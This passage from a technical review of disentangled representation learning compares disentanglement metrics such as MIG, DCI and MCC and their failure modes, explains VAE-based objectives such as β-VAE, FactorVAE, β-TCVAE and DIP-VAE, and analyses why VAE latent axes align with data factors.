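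InfoM is high because each latent is nearly pure, but InfoC and MIG are lower because two latents share the position. Reading the MIG of 0.45 as a measure of modularity would lead to the wrong conclusion that the latents mix the factors. Deleting $z_3$ would raise MIG to 0.70 without making either remaining latent purer. InfoM would fall slightly, to 0.88, because the average would lose a pure latent.

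Metrics for the same property can also give different scores. If position and colour have equal entropy, Ridgeway and Mozer's formula gives this table a modularity of 0.99, while the DCI disentanglement formula gives 0.80. The only impurity is the 0.1 in the second column. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula squares it, which makes it almost vanish, while DCI uses entropy, which reacts strongly to small proportions. Papers sometimes use one name for two formulas. *Measuring Disentanglement* defines completeness as a plain average over factors, which gives 0.60 here. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, weight each factor by its total importance, which gives 0.45.

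### The mean correlation coefficient

Research on identifiability studies when ideal data would determine the factors uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Its usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, compute the correlation between every factor and every latent, find the best one-to-one matching, and average the correlations of the matched pairs:

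$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\mathrm{corr}(v_i,z_{\pi(i)})\right|.$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a different latent to each factor. The search over $\pi$ is necessary because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Without it, a code that stored colour first and position second would score zero against a list with position first. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) gives a similar example. The absolute value makes the sign of each correlation irrelevant. Ordinary correlation is highest for a straight-line relationship. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), Klindt, Schott and colleagues instead used Spearman's rank correlation, which is also 1 for any curve that always rises.

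A code can mix the factors thoroughly and still have an MCC well above zero. In the sum-and-difference code for the disc, each latent mixes position and colour in equal parts. If the two factors are independent and have equal variance, each latent has an absolute correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each factor, so the MCC is about 0.71.

Some theorems guarantee only that a group of latents recovers a group of factors, possibly mixed together. Researchers test for this with $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the code can explain. The sum-and-difference code has an $R^2$ of 1, because a regression can undo the mixing. $R^2$ therefore measures explicitness and can't show whether single latents match single factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026)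 report MCC for single latents and $R^2$ for groups. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning published at major venues from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on DCI.

### How far do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues computed all the older scores for more than 14,000 trained models. On dSprites and two of its variants, most of the scores ranked the models similarly, except for Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity and, to some extent, IRS. On other datasets, including Shapes3D and MPI3D, the scores agreed only mildly. IRS did not correlate strongly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, although in theory changing a factor, as IRS does, should test the same thing as fixing it, as the other two do, when the factors are independent.

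The choice of score can change which model ranks as more disentangled. Two Shapes3D models have traversals that look about equally disentangled, but the first scores higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) and the second scores higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

To find the source of such disagreements, Locatello and colleagues split each table-based score into the table and the rule that turns it into one number, then tried every combination. When the MIG, SAP and DCI completeness rules used the same table, their rankings agreed closely. The DCI disentanglement rule agreed with them less, as expected, since it measures modularity and the other three measure compactness. Changing the table while keeping the rule also changed the rankings, to a degree that depended on the dataset. The choice of table also affected which factors a model appeared to mix. For one Shapes3D model, the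 most entangled pair appeared to be object colour and object size when the table used tree-based importances, but orientation and wall colour when it used mutual information.

This separation explains why, in their original forms, MIG agreed best with DCI disentanglement, which measures a different property, and less well with SAP, which measures the same one. SAP's table has many moderate entries where the other tables have small ones. Locatello and colleagues suspect that chance correlations and poorly trained classifiers produce these moderate entries. Another cause is that the models tend to match latents and factors one to one or mix them in both directions, so modularity and compactness rise and fall together. A strong correlation between two scores is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same property.

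Disagreement between scores affects which models researchers choose. Locatello and colleagues picked the training configuration that did best on one score and compared it with a random choice in a new training run. The selected configuration did at least as well 82% of the time when judged by the same score on the same dataset, and 62% of the time when judged by a different score. Carbonneau and colleagues ran a similar test in *Measuring Disentanglement*, with 36 configurations of the β-VAE on two datasets. Many pairs of scores gave weakly related rankings, and some gave opposite ones.

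Hsu and colleagues found fairly good agreement between InfoMEC and DCI, with rank correlations of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. However, the values are not interchangeable, because a plain autoencoder averaged 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on DCI disentanglement.

### Tests on constructed codes

When scores disagree about a trained model, it is hard to tell which score is wrong, because nobody knows how disentangled the model really is. Several groups have therefore constructed codes with known properties instead of training models. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, concluded from a theoretical analysis that existing scores fail two basic requirements, that every disentangled code gets a high score and that every entangled code gets a low one.

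Carbonneau and colleagues built a code for eight factors in which each latent is the average of two neighbouring factors. The BetaVAE score was still perfect, because each factor affects its own pair of latents. Holding a factor fixed makes the differences in its pair smaller, so a linear classifier can recognise the pair. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) similarly reports a BetaVAE score of 0.96 for a code in which a rotation has mixed the factors. For the same code, the FactorVAE score was 0.34, no better than for random numbers, while MIG was 0.17 and DCI disentanglement was 0.40.

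Whether a rotated code should score low depends on the purpose. Carbonneau and colleagues would like metrics to also count factors as separate when they lie along directions that don't line up with the latent axes, as the symmetry-based definition does. But if the aim is one concept per latent, a low score is correct and the BetaVAE score is misleading.

Copies of a factor are a problem for scores based on gaps. MIG was 0 both for a code that stored every factor twice and for one that stored every factor four times, because the top two entries in each row were equal. DCI completeness, with importances from a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged), fell from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four. With importances from the lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, DCI completeness was 1.0 for both codes because the lasso gave weight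 to only one copy of each factor.

The lasso caused another error on codes made of pure noise. It left a few weights above zero by chance, and each looked like a link between one latent and one factor, so DCI disentanglement and completeness were both above 0.3. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity also scores noise too highly, because it divides by the largest entry in the column, however small that entry is.

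Incomplete labels can lower the scores of a well-disentangled code. Carbonneau and colleagues gave each of eight factors its own latent but labelled only some of the factors, so the latents for the unlabelled factors looked like noise. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score and IRS fell, though the code had not changed, while DCI's weights protected it from this error. Real images always have unlabelled factors, so the problem matters outside test datasets.

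### Bins and classifier settings

Carbonneau and colleagues also tested codes in which each latent is a curved but always rising function of one factor. Such codes are perfectly modular and compact. But when the curve was steep at the ends and the bins had equal width, most images fell into the middle bins, which lowered the estimated mutual information and therefore many of the scores. Noise has a similar effect because it pushes some codes into neighbouring bins.

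Hsu and colleagues computed InfoM and InfoC for three trained models with several binning schemes, and the scores changed drastically from one scheme to another. They replaced binning with an estimator based on distances to nearby data points. Changing the number of neighbours this estimator uses made little difference to the scores.

DCI doesn't use bins, but its scores depend on the model that predicts the factors. Hsu and colleagues found it highly sensitive to the maximum depth of the trees. They warn that disentanglement and completeness are easy to overestimate unless one chooses the depth that predicts the factors best. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, overfitted trees have the opposite effect, making a code look less modular and compact than it is. They still rated DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, although it was by far the slowest method in their tests.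 Their comparison predates InfoMEC. Locatello and colleagues also recommend the DCI rule, ideally applied to both a tree-based table and a mutual-information table.

Sample size also affects how reliable the scores are. Locatello and colleagues got nearly the same rankings when they computed the scores twice with 10,000 labelled images, but the rankings were much less stable with 100.

### Correlated factors, missing factors and extra latents

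Joshi and colleagues examined MCC, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement on constructed codes. All three worked well when the factors were independent and the code had exactly one latent per factor, but each could fail otherwise.

Correlation between factors can inflate MCC. Take a code that mixes two factors with equal variance,

$$z_1=v_1+\varepsilon v_2,\qquad z_2=\varepsilon v_1+v_2,$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the factors. From Joshi and colleagues' derivation, the MCC is

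$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the score is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 for factors with a correlation of 0.9. The encoder mixes the factors equally in both cases, but the score rises because each factor can be predicted well from the other. In codes for ten factors, DCI disentanglement fell almost to zero after only moderate mixing, which made a recoverable code hard to tell from a useless one. $R^2$ was unaffected by correlation, but it doesn't test individual latents.

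Some metrics can fail to detect missing factors. Joshi and colleagues' MCC averages only over matched pairs, so it stayed at 1.0 for a code that kept one factor out of ten, while $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors lost. Their results for DCI disentanglement conflict. They prove that with enough data the score approaches 1 however many factors are missing, because a missing factor adds nothing to the table, but the score declines in one of their simulations. The proof follows directly from the formula, so it is safer to check informativeness as well.

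A code can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it does encode determine the missing one. For example, voltage in an electrical circuit equals current times resistance, so a code for current and resistance already determines the voltage. None of the tested scores could distinguish this harmless omission from the loss of an independent factor.

Extra latents distort the scores in both directions, most seriously when a code has many more latents than factors. When each factor was spread over its own group of latents, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. For codes that mixed all the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten. With two latents per factor, the ratio Hsu and colleagues used, the scores still distinguished mixed codes from unmixed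 ones.

Finally, matching can find patterns in noise. If a code has $m$ latents that are unrelated to the factors, and the test uses $n$ images, the expected MCC is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

when there are far more latents than factors, because the matching picks the largest of many chance correlations. In one simulation with half as many latents as images, the MCC of pure noise was 0.83. Joshi and colleagues distrust MCC whenever there is more than one latent per ten images. Their formula suggests that this rule is too strict for large codes, since the number of latents enters only through its logarithm. For 4,096 latents it gives 0.24 with 300 images but only 0.06 with 4,096 images. Their other advice is easier to apply: compute the score for a random code of the same size and report it alongside the result.

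### Measuring without labels

The need for labels is awkward because the methods under test are meant to work without them. Anyone with labels for every factor could use them in training. Kim and Mnih called for a reliable score that needs no labels, but Carbonneau and colleagues note in their review that few such scores exist.

As a partial substitute, *ICE-BeeM* uses MCC to match the latents from one training run with those from another that started from different random weights. A consistently high score means that training keeps arriving at nearly the same code. It doesn't mean that the latents match factors, since two runs that both learned the sum-and-difference code would agree perfectly.

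## Which training objectives encourage it?

Most disentanglement scores require labels, so a method that learns from unlabelled images can't use them as its training objective. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers instead modified the VAE's objective, mostly to make the latents more statistically independent. If the factors vary independently in the data, a code with one factor per latent has independent latents. But latents can also be independent when each one mixes several factors, so independence is only an indirect target.

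### Three parts of the divergence term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the VAE's penalty, the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, into three parts. The split uses the aggregated posterior, which is the distribution of codes for the whole dataset:

$$q(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(z\mid x_i).$$

Let $q(z_j)$ be the distribution of latent $j$ alone. For any image $x$ and code $z$,

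$$\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)},$$

because the extra numerators and denominators cancel and the prior treats the latents as independent. Averaging over images and their codes gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\mathrm{TC}(z)+\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

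The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a code contains about which image it came from. The total correlation $\mathrm{TC}(z)$ measures how dependent the latents are on one another, and is zero when they are independent. The last sum compares each latent's distribution over the dataset with the prior's bell curve.

Two Gaussian latents with a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of

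$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.8^2)\approx 0.51\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. With a correlation of 0.4, the total correlation is only 0.09 nats.

Total correlation also detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses. If the disc's position and colour are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, the two latents in the sum-and-difference code, $z_1=p+h$ and $z_2=p-h$, have zero correlation but are still dependent. For example, if $z_1$ is 2, the disc must be blue and at the right edge, so $z_2$ must be 0. Without encoder noise, the total correlation of this code is $1-\ln 2$, or about 0.31 nats, compared with zero for the code that stores position and colour separately.

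The main methods differ in how they weight the three parts, or in what they add to them:

| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Each latent against the prior | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | none |
| AnnealedVAE | – | – | – | holds the sum of the three parts near a rising target |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | none |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | none |
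| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | adds a penalty on the latents' covariances |

### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced the simplest change, which multiplies the whole penalty by a constant β greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With β = 4, a latent that would add 2.3 nats to an ordinary VAE's penalty adds 9.2, so it has to improve the reconstruction by more than 9.2 nats to be worth keeping. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β using weakly labelled data or, if there are no labels, by visual inspection. They used values from 4 to 250, depending on the dataset.

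Chen and colleagues attribute β-VAE's success to the extra weight on total correlation. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offer another explanation, based on noise in the code. A large penalty makes the encoder's distributions broad, so those of different images overlap and the same code could often have come from several images. The decoder's resulting errors are smallest if images with neighbouring codes look alike. Training therefore favours a code in which a small step along a latent makes a small change to the image.

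Burgess and colleagues demonstrated this on images of a blurry spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latents. In places, a small change to one latent made the spot jump or produced an image with two spots. With β = 150, the model used two latents and the spot moved smoothly. Smoothness alone would allow the latents to be any rotated mixture of the two positions, so they attribute the alignment of the latents with the horizontal and vertical axes to the encoder's independent noise in each latent.

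### What a large β costs

The multiplier β also applies to the mutual information between image and code, which the decoder needs. With a squared-error reconstruction term, dividing the β-VAE objective by β gives the objective of an ordinary VAE that assumes β times as much noise variance in the pixels. Encoding details smaller than this assumed noise isn't worth the penalty. The decoder then minimizes its error by producing the average of all the images that could have led to a given code, which is blurred because those images differ slightly.

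In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) found that raising β from 1 to 60 on dSprites increased the SAP score, which measures compactness, from 0.04 to 0.55. But the reconstruction error rose more than sixfold, and every generated shape looked like a hazy blob.

A high β can also cause posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution for a latent equals the prior for every image, so the latent carries no information. Some collapse is harmless, since a model with ten latents can represent five factors using only five of them, but it is harmful when the code loses a factor. If every latent collapses, the total correlation is zero even though the code is useless.

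Collapse can happen without a large β if the decoder is powerful enough to model the images without the code. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain why the standard objective does not prevent this. It adds the reconstruction loss and the divergence, so one nat less of divergence offsets one nat more of reconstruction loss. Models with the same total loss can therefore differ widely in how much they use the code, and some ignore it.

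### AnnealedVAE

Burgess and colleagues proposed giving the code little capacity at first and raising it during training. Their objective, which later papers call AnnealedVAE, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\gamma\,\Big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\Big|.$$

The constant γ, set to 1,000, holds the divergence close to the target $C$. For dSprites, $C$ rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. By the end of training, the code can therefore hold a lot of information and the reconstructions can be sharp, whereas a β-VAE penalizes information in the code equally heavily throughout training.

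In theory, factors enter the code one at a time, starting with those that improve the reconstruction most. To check this, Burgess and colleagues built a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites instead of images. It scaled each factor by a learned amount, added learned noise and passed the result to a decoder, which let them measure how much capacity went to each factor. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, because drawing a shape even a few pixels out of place greatly increases the reconstruction error. Scale entered at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right orientation by 23.8.

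The target is an upper limit on the information in the code. The dataset has 737,280 images, so a code can carry at most ln 737,280 ≈ 13.5 nats of information about which image it came from. If the divergence is 25 nats, at least 11.5 of them come from the other two parts of the split.

Burgess and colleagues then trained the full model, with ten latents, on a coloured version of dSprites. In the traversals, five latents separately controlled vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation. Three more controlled colour, and the last two had collapsed. The reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals by eye. On images of chairs, it was less clear what the latents ought to represent, though most traversals changed only one or a few recognisable features.

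### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih argued that disentangling may not require any extra penalty on the mutual information. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts only a multiple of the total correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

The last divergence is the total correlation. Computing it directly would require running the whole dataset through the encoder at every training step, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network, called a discriminator:

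1. Encode a batch of images and draw a code for each.
2. Encode another batch and shuffle the values of each latent separately across the batch. A shuffled code might combine the position of one disc with the colour of another.
3. Train the discriminator to output $D(z)$, the probability that a code $z$ is an original and not a shuffled one.
4. Estimate the total correlation as the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over the original codes, and train the encoder and decoder to reduce it.

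Shuffling preserves the distribution of each latent but removes any dependence between latents. If a code is four times as likely among the originals as among the shuffled codes, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.8, and 0.8/0.2 recovers the ratio of 4. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the total correlation exactly. Kim and Mnih's discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and a higher γ lowered it further.

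On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average was about 0.82 on the FactorVAE score, a disentanglement metric introduced with the model, against 0.73 for β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the two models' best averages were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only about 1.5% lower. Neither model reliably separated shape from the other factors on either dataset.

Chen and colleagues arrived at the same objective independently. Their β-TCVAE gives the total correlation a weight of β and the other two parts a weight of 1, so β = 6 corresponds to γ = 5 in FactorVAE. The two methods differ in how they estimate the penalty.

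β-TCVAE needs no discriminator. It estimates the density $q(z)$ from the current batch of $M$ images. An average over a random batch would usually be far too low, because the image that produced the code contributes most to its density and is unlikely to be in the batch. Chen and colleagues therefore include that image and adjust the weights:

$$\log q(z_i)\approx\log\left(\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}q(z_i\mid x_j)\right),$$

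where $z_i$ is a code drawn for image $x_i$ and $N$ is the size of the dataset. They use a similar estimate for each latent separately. The estimate is too low on average. Their appendix also gives an unbiased estimate of $q(z)$, in which the code's own image has a weight of $1/N$ and the other images share the rest.

β-TCVAE offered a better tradeoff than β-VAE between modelling the images and scoring well on MIG, a measure of compactness. At high β, the penalty on mutual information made β-VAE's latents less useful, while β-TCVAE continued to score well. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE also found two subtle properties that β-VAE missed, the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs.

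Chen and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on mutual information, which made no significant difference. Their results support raising the weight on total correlation alone, but don't show that the ordinary VAE's penalty on mutual information does any harm.

Averaged over 40 runs per setting, lower total correlation went with higher MIG, more strongly for β-TCVAE than for β-VAE. Individual runs were less predictable. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, but the rest could still score poorly. Locatello and colleagues later found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice among these methods.

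### DIP-VAE

Kumar and colleagues avoided estimating a divergence altogether. Their two DIP-VAE objectives (the letters stand for "disentangled inferred prior") penalise the latents' covariances. Let $S$ be a covariance matrix, with the variance of each latent on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Both versions maximise

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}^2-\lambda_d\sum_i(S_{ii}-1)^2,$$

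where the ELBO is the ordinary VAE objective. The penalty pushes $S$ towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal term is needed because a model could otherwise reduce the covariances simply by shrinking every latent. Kumar and colleagues compute $S$ from the current batch, and a running estimate over many batches brought no significant improvement.

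In DIP-VAE-I, $S$ is the covariance matrix of the encoder's means. In DIP-VAE-II, it is that of the noisy codes,

$$S=\mathrm{Cov}[\mu(x)]+\mathbb{E}[\Sigma(x)],$$

where $\Sigma(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of the encoder's noise variances. The difference matters when there are more latents than factors. DIP-VAE-I pushes the variance of every mean towards 1, which keeps all the latents in use and can split one factor across several. DIP-VAE-II allows a spare latent to be pure noise with a variance of 1.

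Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on dSprites:

| Model | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ_od = 10 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 5 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ_od = 500 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I improved on the VAE's SAP score with almost no increase in reconstruction error. DIP-VAE-II's best score came with more than four times the VAE's error, so the conflict between disentanglement and accurate reconstruction was reduced but not eliminated. On photographs of celebrities' faces, which have many more factors, DIP-VAE-I nearly matched the SAP score of a β-VAE with β = 32. Its error was only 3% above the VAE's, compared with 79% for the β-VAE.

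Covariance is easy to compute but is a weaker test than total correlation. The two latents of the sum-and-difference code have zero covariance, so the off-diagonal penalty does not favor the separate code for the disc.

### Independent latents that are not disentangled

Total correlation can also be misleading. Kim and Mnih point out that it is zero if all but one latent collapse, even though the code is then not disentangled, so they compare models at similar reconstruction errors.

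Independent latents can also split one factor between them, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls "factor disintegration". On Shapes3D, a VAE with highly independent latents used two or more of them for wall colour, each controlling part of the range of hues. Such a code can be modular, with each latent encoding only one factor, but it is not compact, because several latents encode the same factor.

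One latent can also carry several concepts. Chen and colleagues found 15 recognisable attributes in a β-TCVAE trained on celebrity faces, but moustaches shared a latent with glasses, and smiles shared one with shadows. Some attributes appeared only when the researchers moved the latent in one direction from its average, so the other direction could encode something else.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that the more fundamental requirement is for factors to change the image in locally orthogonal directions, and that the factors need not be statistically independent.

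### InfoGAN

InfoGAN, from 2016, pursues the same goal with a generative adversarial network, so it has no encoder to compress images and no reconstruction error. In an ordinary network of this kind, the generator turns random noise into an image and may use the noise in any tangled way. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, added a short code $c$ to the generator's input and rewarded mutual information between the code and the generated image:

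$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(D,G)-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid x)\big]+H(c)\Big).$$

Here $V(D,G)$ is the usual adversarial objective for the discriminator $D$ and the generator $G$, and $Q$ is a network that predicts the code from the generated image $x$. The term in large brackets never exceeds the true mutual information, so raising it makes the generator's output depend on the code.

One model trained on images of handwritten digits had one code with ten categories and two continuous codes. The categories came to match the ten digits without any labels in training. When researchers then paired each category with a digit and used the code to classify images, the error rate was 5%. One continuous code controlled the digit's slant and the other its width.

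Kim and Mnih later tested a version of InfoGAN with more stable training on dSprites, and it scored low. Even in the best run, scale was the only factor with its own continuous latent, and a latent meant for the three shapes contained information about position. Kim and Mnih did not search extensively for a better network design, so these scores may understate what InfoGAN can do.

### Extensions in 2026

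Researchers still extend this family, often by giving the latents a more specific structure instead of assuming they are all alike and independent. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues introduced DecVAE, a model for signals such as speech, in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (January 2026). It splits a recording into frequency components, and a shared encoder maps each component to its own group of latents. DecVAE has no decoder. A contrastive loss, which trains a network by comparing codes, pushes the components' codes apart while making their mixture match the code of the original recording. Each group of latents has a Gaussian prior.

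On simulated speech, where both the vowel and the speaker's identity depended only on frequencies, DecVAE beat VAE-based methods on disentanglement and informativeness. On recordings of real speech, it scored higher on disentanglement, informativeness, robustness and explicitness, but lower on modularity. The DCI disentanglement score also measures modularity, so the results conflict on whether DecVAE's latents came closer to encoding one factor each. Ziogas and colleagues expect the method to help only when the factors occupy different frequency bands.

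LBM-VAE, from November 2026, changes the prior. Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, treat the codes of a dataset as a table with a row for each image and a column for each latent. The model sorts the rows into groups and the columns into groups, which divides the table into blocks. For an image $i$ in row group $k$ and a latent $j$ in column group $l$, the prior is

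$$z_{ij}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{kl},\sigma_{kl}^2),$$

so each block has its own mean and variance, which the model learns. Latents that vary in similar ways across the groups of images tend to end up in the same column group, and one factor can occupy a whole group. The user sets only the maximum number of column groups, and training determines their sizes.

On Shapes3D, averaged over ten runs, LBM-VAE had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.90, against 0.60 for β-VAE and 0.74 for β-TCVAE. Its MIG was 0.45, against 0.27 and 0.31. Adding a penalty called HFS to the two older methods raised MIG to 0.62 for β-VAE and 0.53 for β-TCVAE. A lower MIG is expected when a method is designed to spread a factor across several latents.

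In one trained model, one group of latents controlled only the object's orientation and another controlled only the wall colour, but a third mixed the object's colour and shape with the floor colour. The comparison also favoured LBM-VAE in two ways. Essalih and colleagues set its maximum number of column groups to six, the number of factors in the dataset, and its number of image groups to four, the number of object shapes. A user with unlabelled data would not know these numbers. They also gave LBM-VAE 15 latents and the older methods 10. Joshi and colleagues found with constructed codes that extra latents alone can raise the DCI disentanglement score.

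## Why do the axes of a variational autoencoder line up with factors at all?

The VAE and its main variants share a prior that gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. The prior is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so the density at a code depends only on the code's distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Suppose that the disc's position $p$ and colour $h$ are independent and follow the prior's bell curve instead of being spread evenly. Rotating the separate code by 45° gives the sum-and-difference code, apart from order and scale:

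$$\frac{p-h}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad \frac{p+h}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These latents are also independent and also follow the bell curve, so the total correlation is zero for both codes.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved the general result in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. With a rotationally symmetric prior, rotating the code changes neither the likelihood nor the ELBO, as long as the encoder's distributions rotate with it. The standard encoder's noise is independent in each latent, so its distribution for an image is an ellipse whose axes lie along the latents. Researchers call this a diagonal posterior, because its covariance matrix has zeros off the diagonal. Rotating the code would tilt the ellipse, which the standard encoder can't do. Researchers probably adopted the diagonal posterior because it makes computation easier, hence the "by accident" in the title.

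### How independent noise favours some axes

The decoder's Jacobian is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent. Its column $c_j$ shows how the image changes when latent $j$ rises slightly, and the length of the column shows how strongly. If the noise is small, it adds on average

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\lVert c_j\rVert^2$$

to the squared reconstruction error. Training can't simply shrink every $\sigma_j$, because less noise means a larger Kullback-Leibler penalty. For informative latents, the part of the penalty that depends on the noise is close to $-\sum_j\log\sigma_j$. A fixed penalty therefore fixes the product of the noise levels, and the remaining freedom is in how to distribute the noise. The error is lowest when latents with a strong effect on the image get little noise and the others get more.

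Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns two latents, $x$ and $y$, into three outputs: $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. Its columns are $(4,-3,5)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, with squared lengths of 50 and 3. The noise adds $50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2$ to the error. If the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ must equal $s$, the lowest possible value is

$$2\sqrt{50\cdot 3}\;s\approx 24.5\,s,$$

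with about 17 times as much noise variance on $y$ as on $x$. Now rotate the latents by 45° and let the decoder undo the rotation. The squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest value rises to about $52.4\,s$. Without noise, both decoders could produce exactly the same outputs. With noise, the rotated one makes more than twice the error.

In general, the lowest error grows with the product of the columns' lengths. Rotating the latents changes these lengths but not the area of the parallelogram that the columns span (or the volume, with more than two latents). The product of the lengths is never smaller than that area and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal, so the best rotation makes them orthogonal. In the example, the original columns meet at 109°, and a further rotation of about 5° would make them orthogonal and lower the error to $23.2\,s$.

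Position and colour meet this condition for the disc. Recolouring changes all the disc's pixels in the same way, while moving it changes the pixels at its left and right edges in opposite ways. The pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes add up to zero, so the columns are orthogonal. If one factor changes the image more than the other, the sum-and-difference code has a larger error for the same penalty.

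### Principal directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A plain linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA, but its latents can lie along any axes within it. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that a linear VAE with a simplified objective also recovers PCA's axes, apart from their order and sign.

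Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, explains this through a probabilistic version of PCA, whose best-fitting decoders are all rotations of one another. For a decoder rotated by $R$, the exact distribution of codes given an image has the covariance matrix

$$\sigma^2R^\top\Lambda^{-1}R,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in the pixels and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the data's variances along the principal directions. If these variances all differ, the covariance matrix is diagonal only when $R$ merely reorders the latents or flips their signs. Every other rotation leaves a gap between the exact distribution and the closest one that a diagonal encoder can produce, and that gap lowers the ELBO.

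Principal directions coincide with factors if each factor changes the data in a direction orthogonal to the others and the factors account for different amounts of variance. Rolínek and colleagues tested the requirement for different variances with two independent factors, spread evenly over a square or rectangle and mapped linearly into three dimensions. Their disentanglement score, a relative of MIG, depended on the ratio between the factors' scales:

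| Ratio of scales | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

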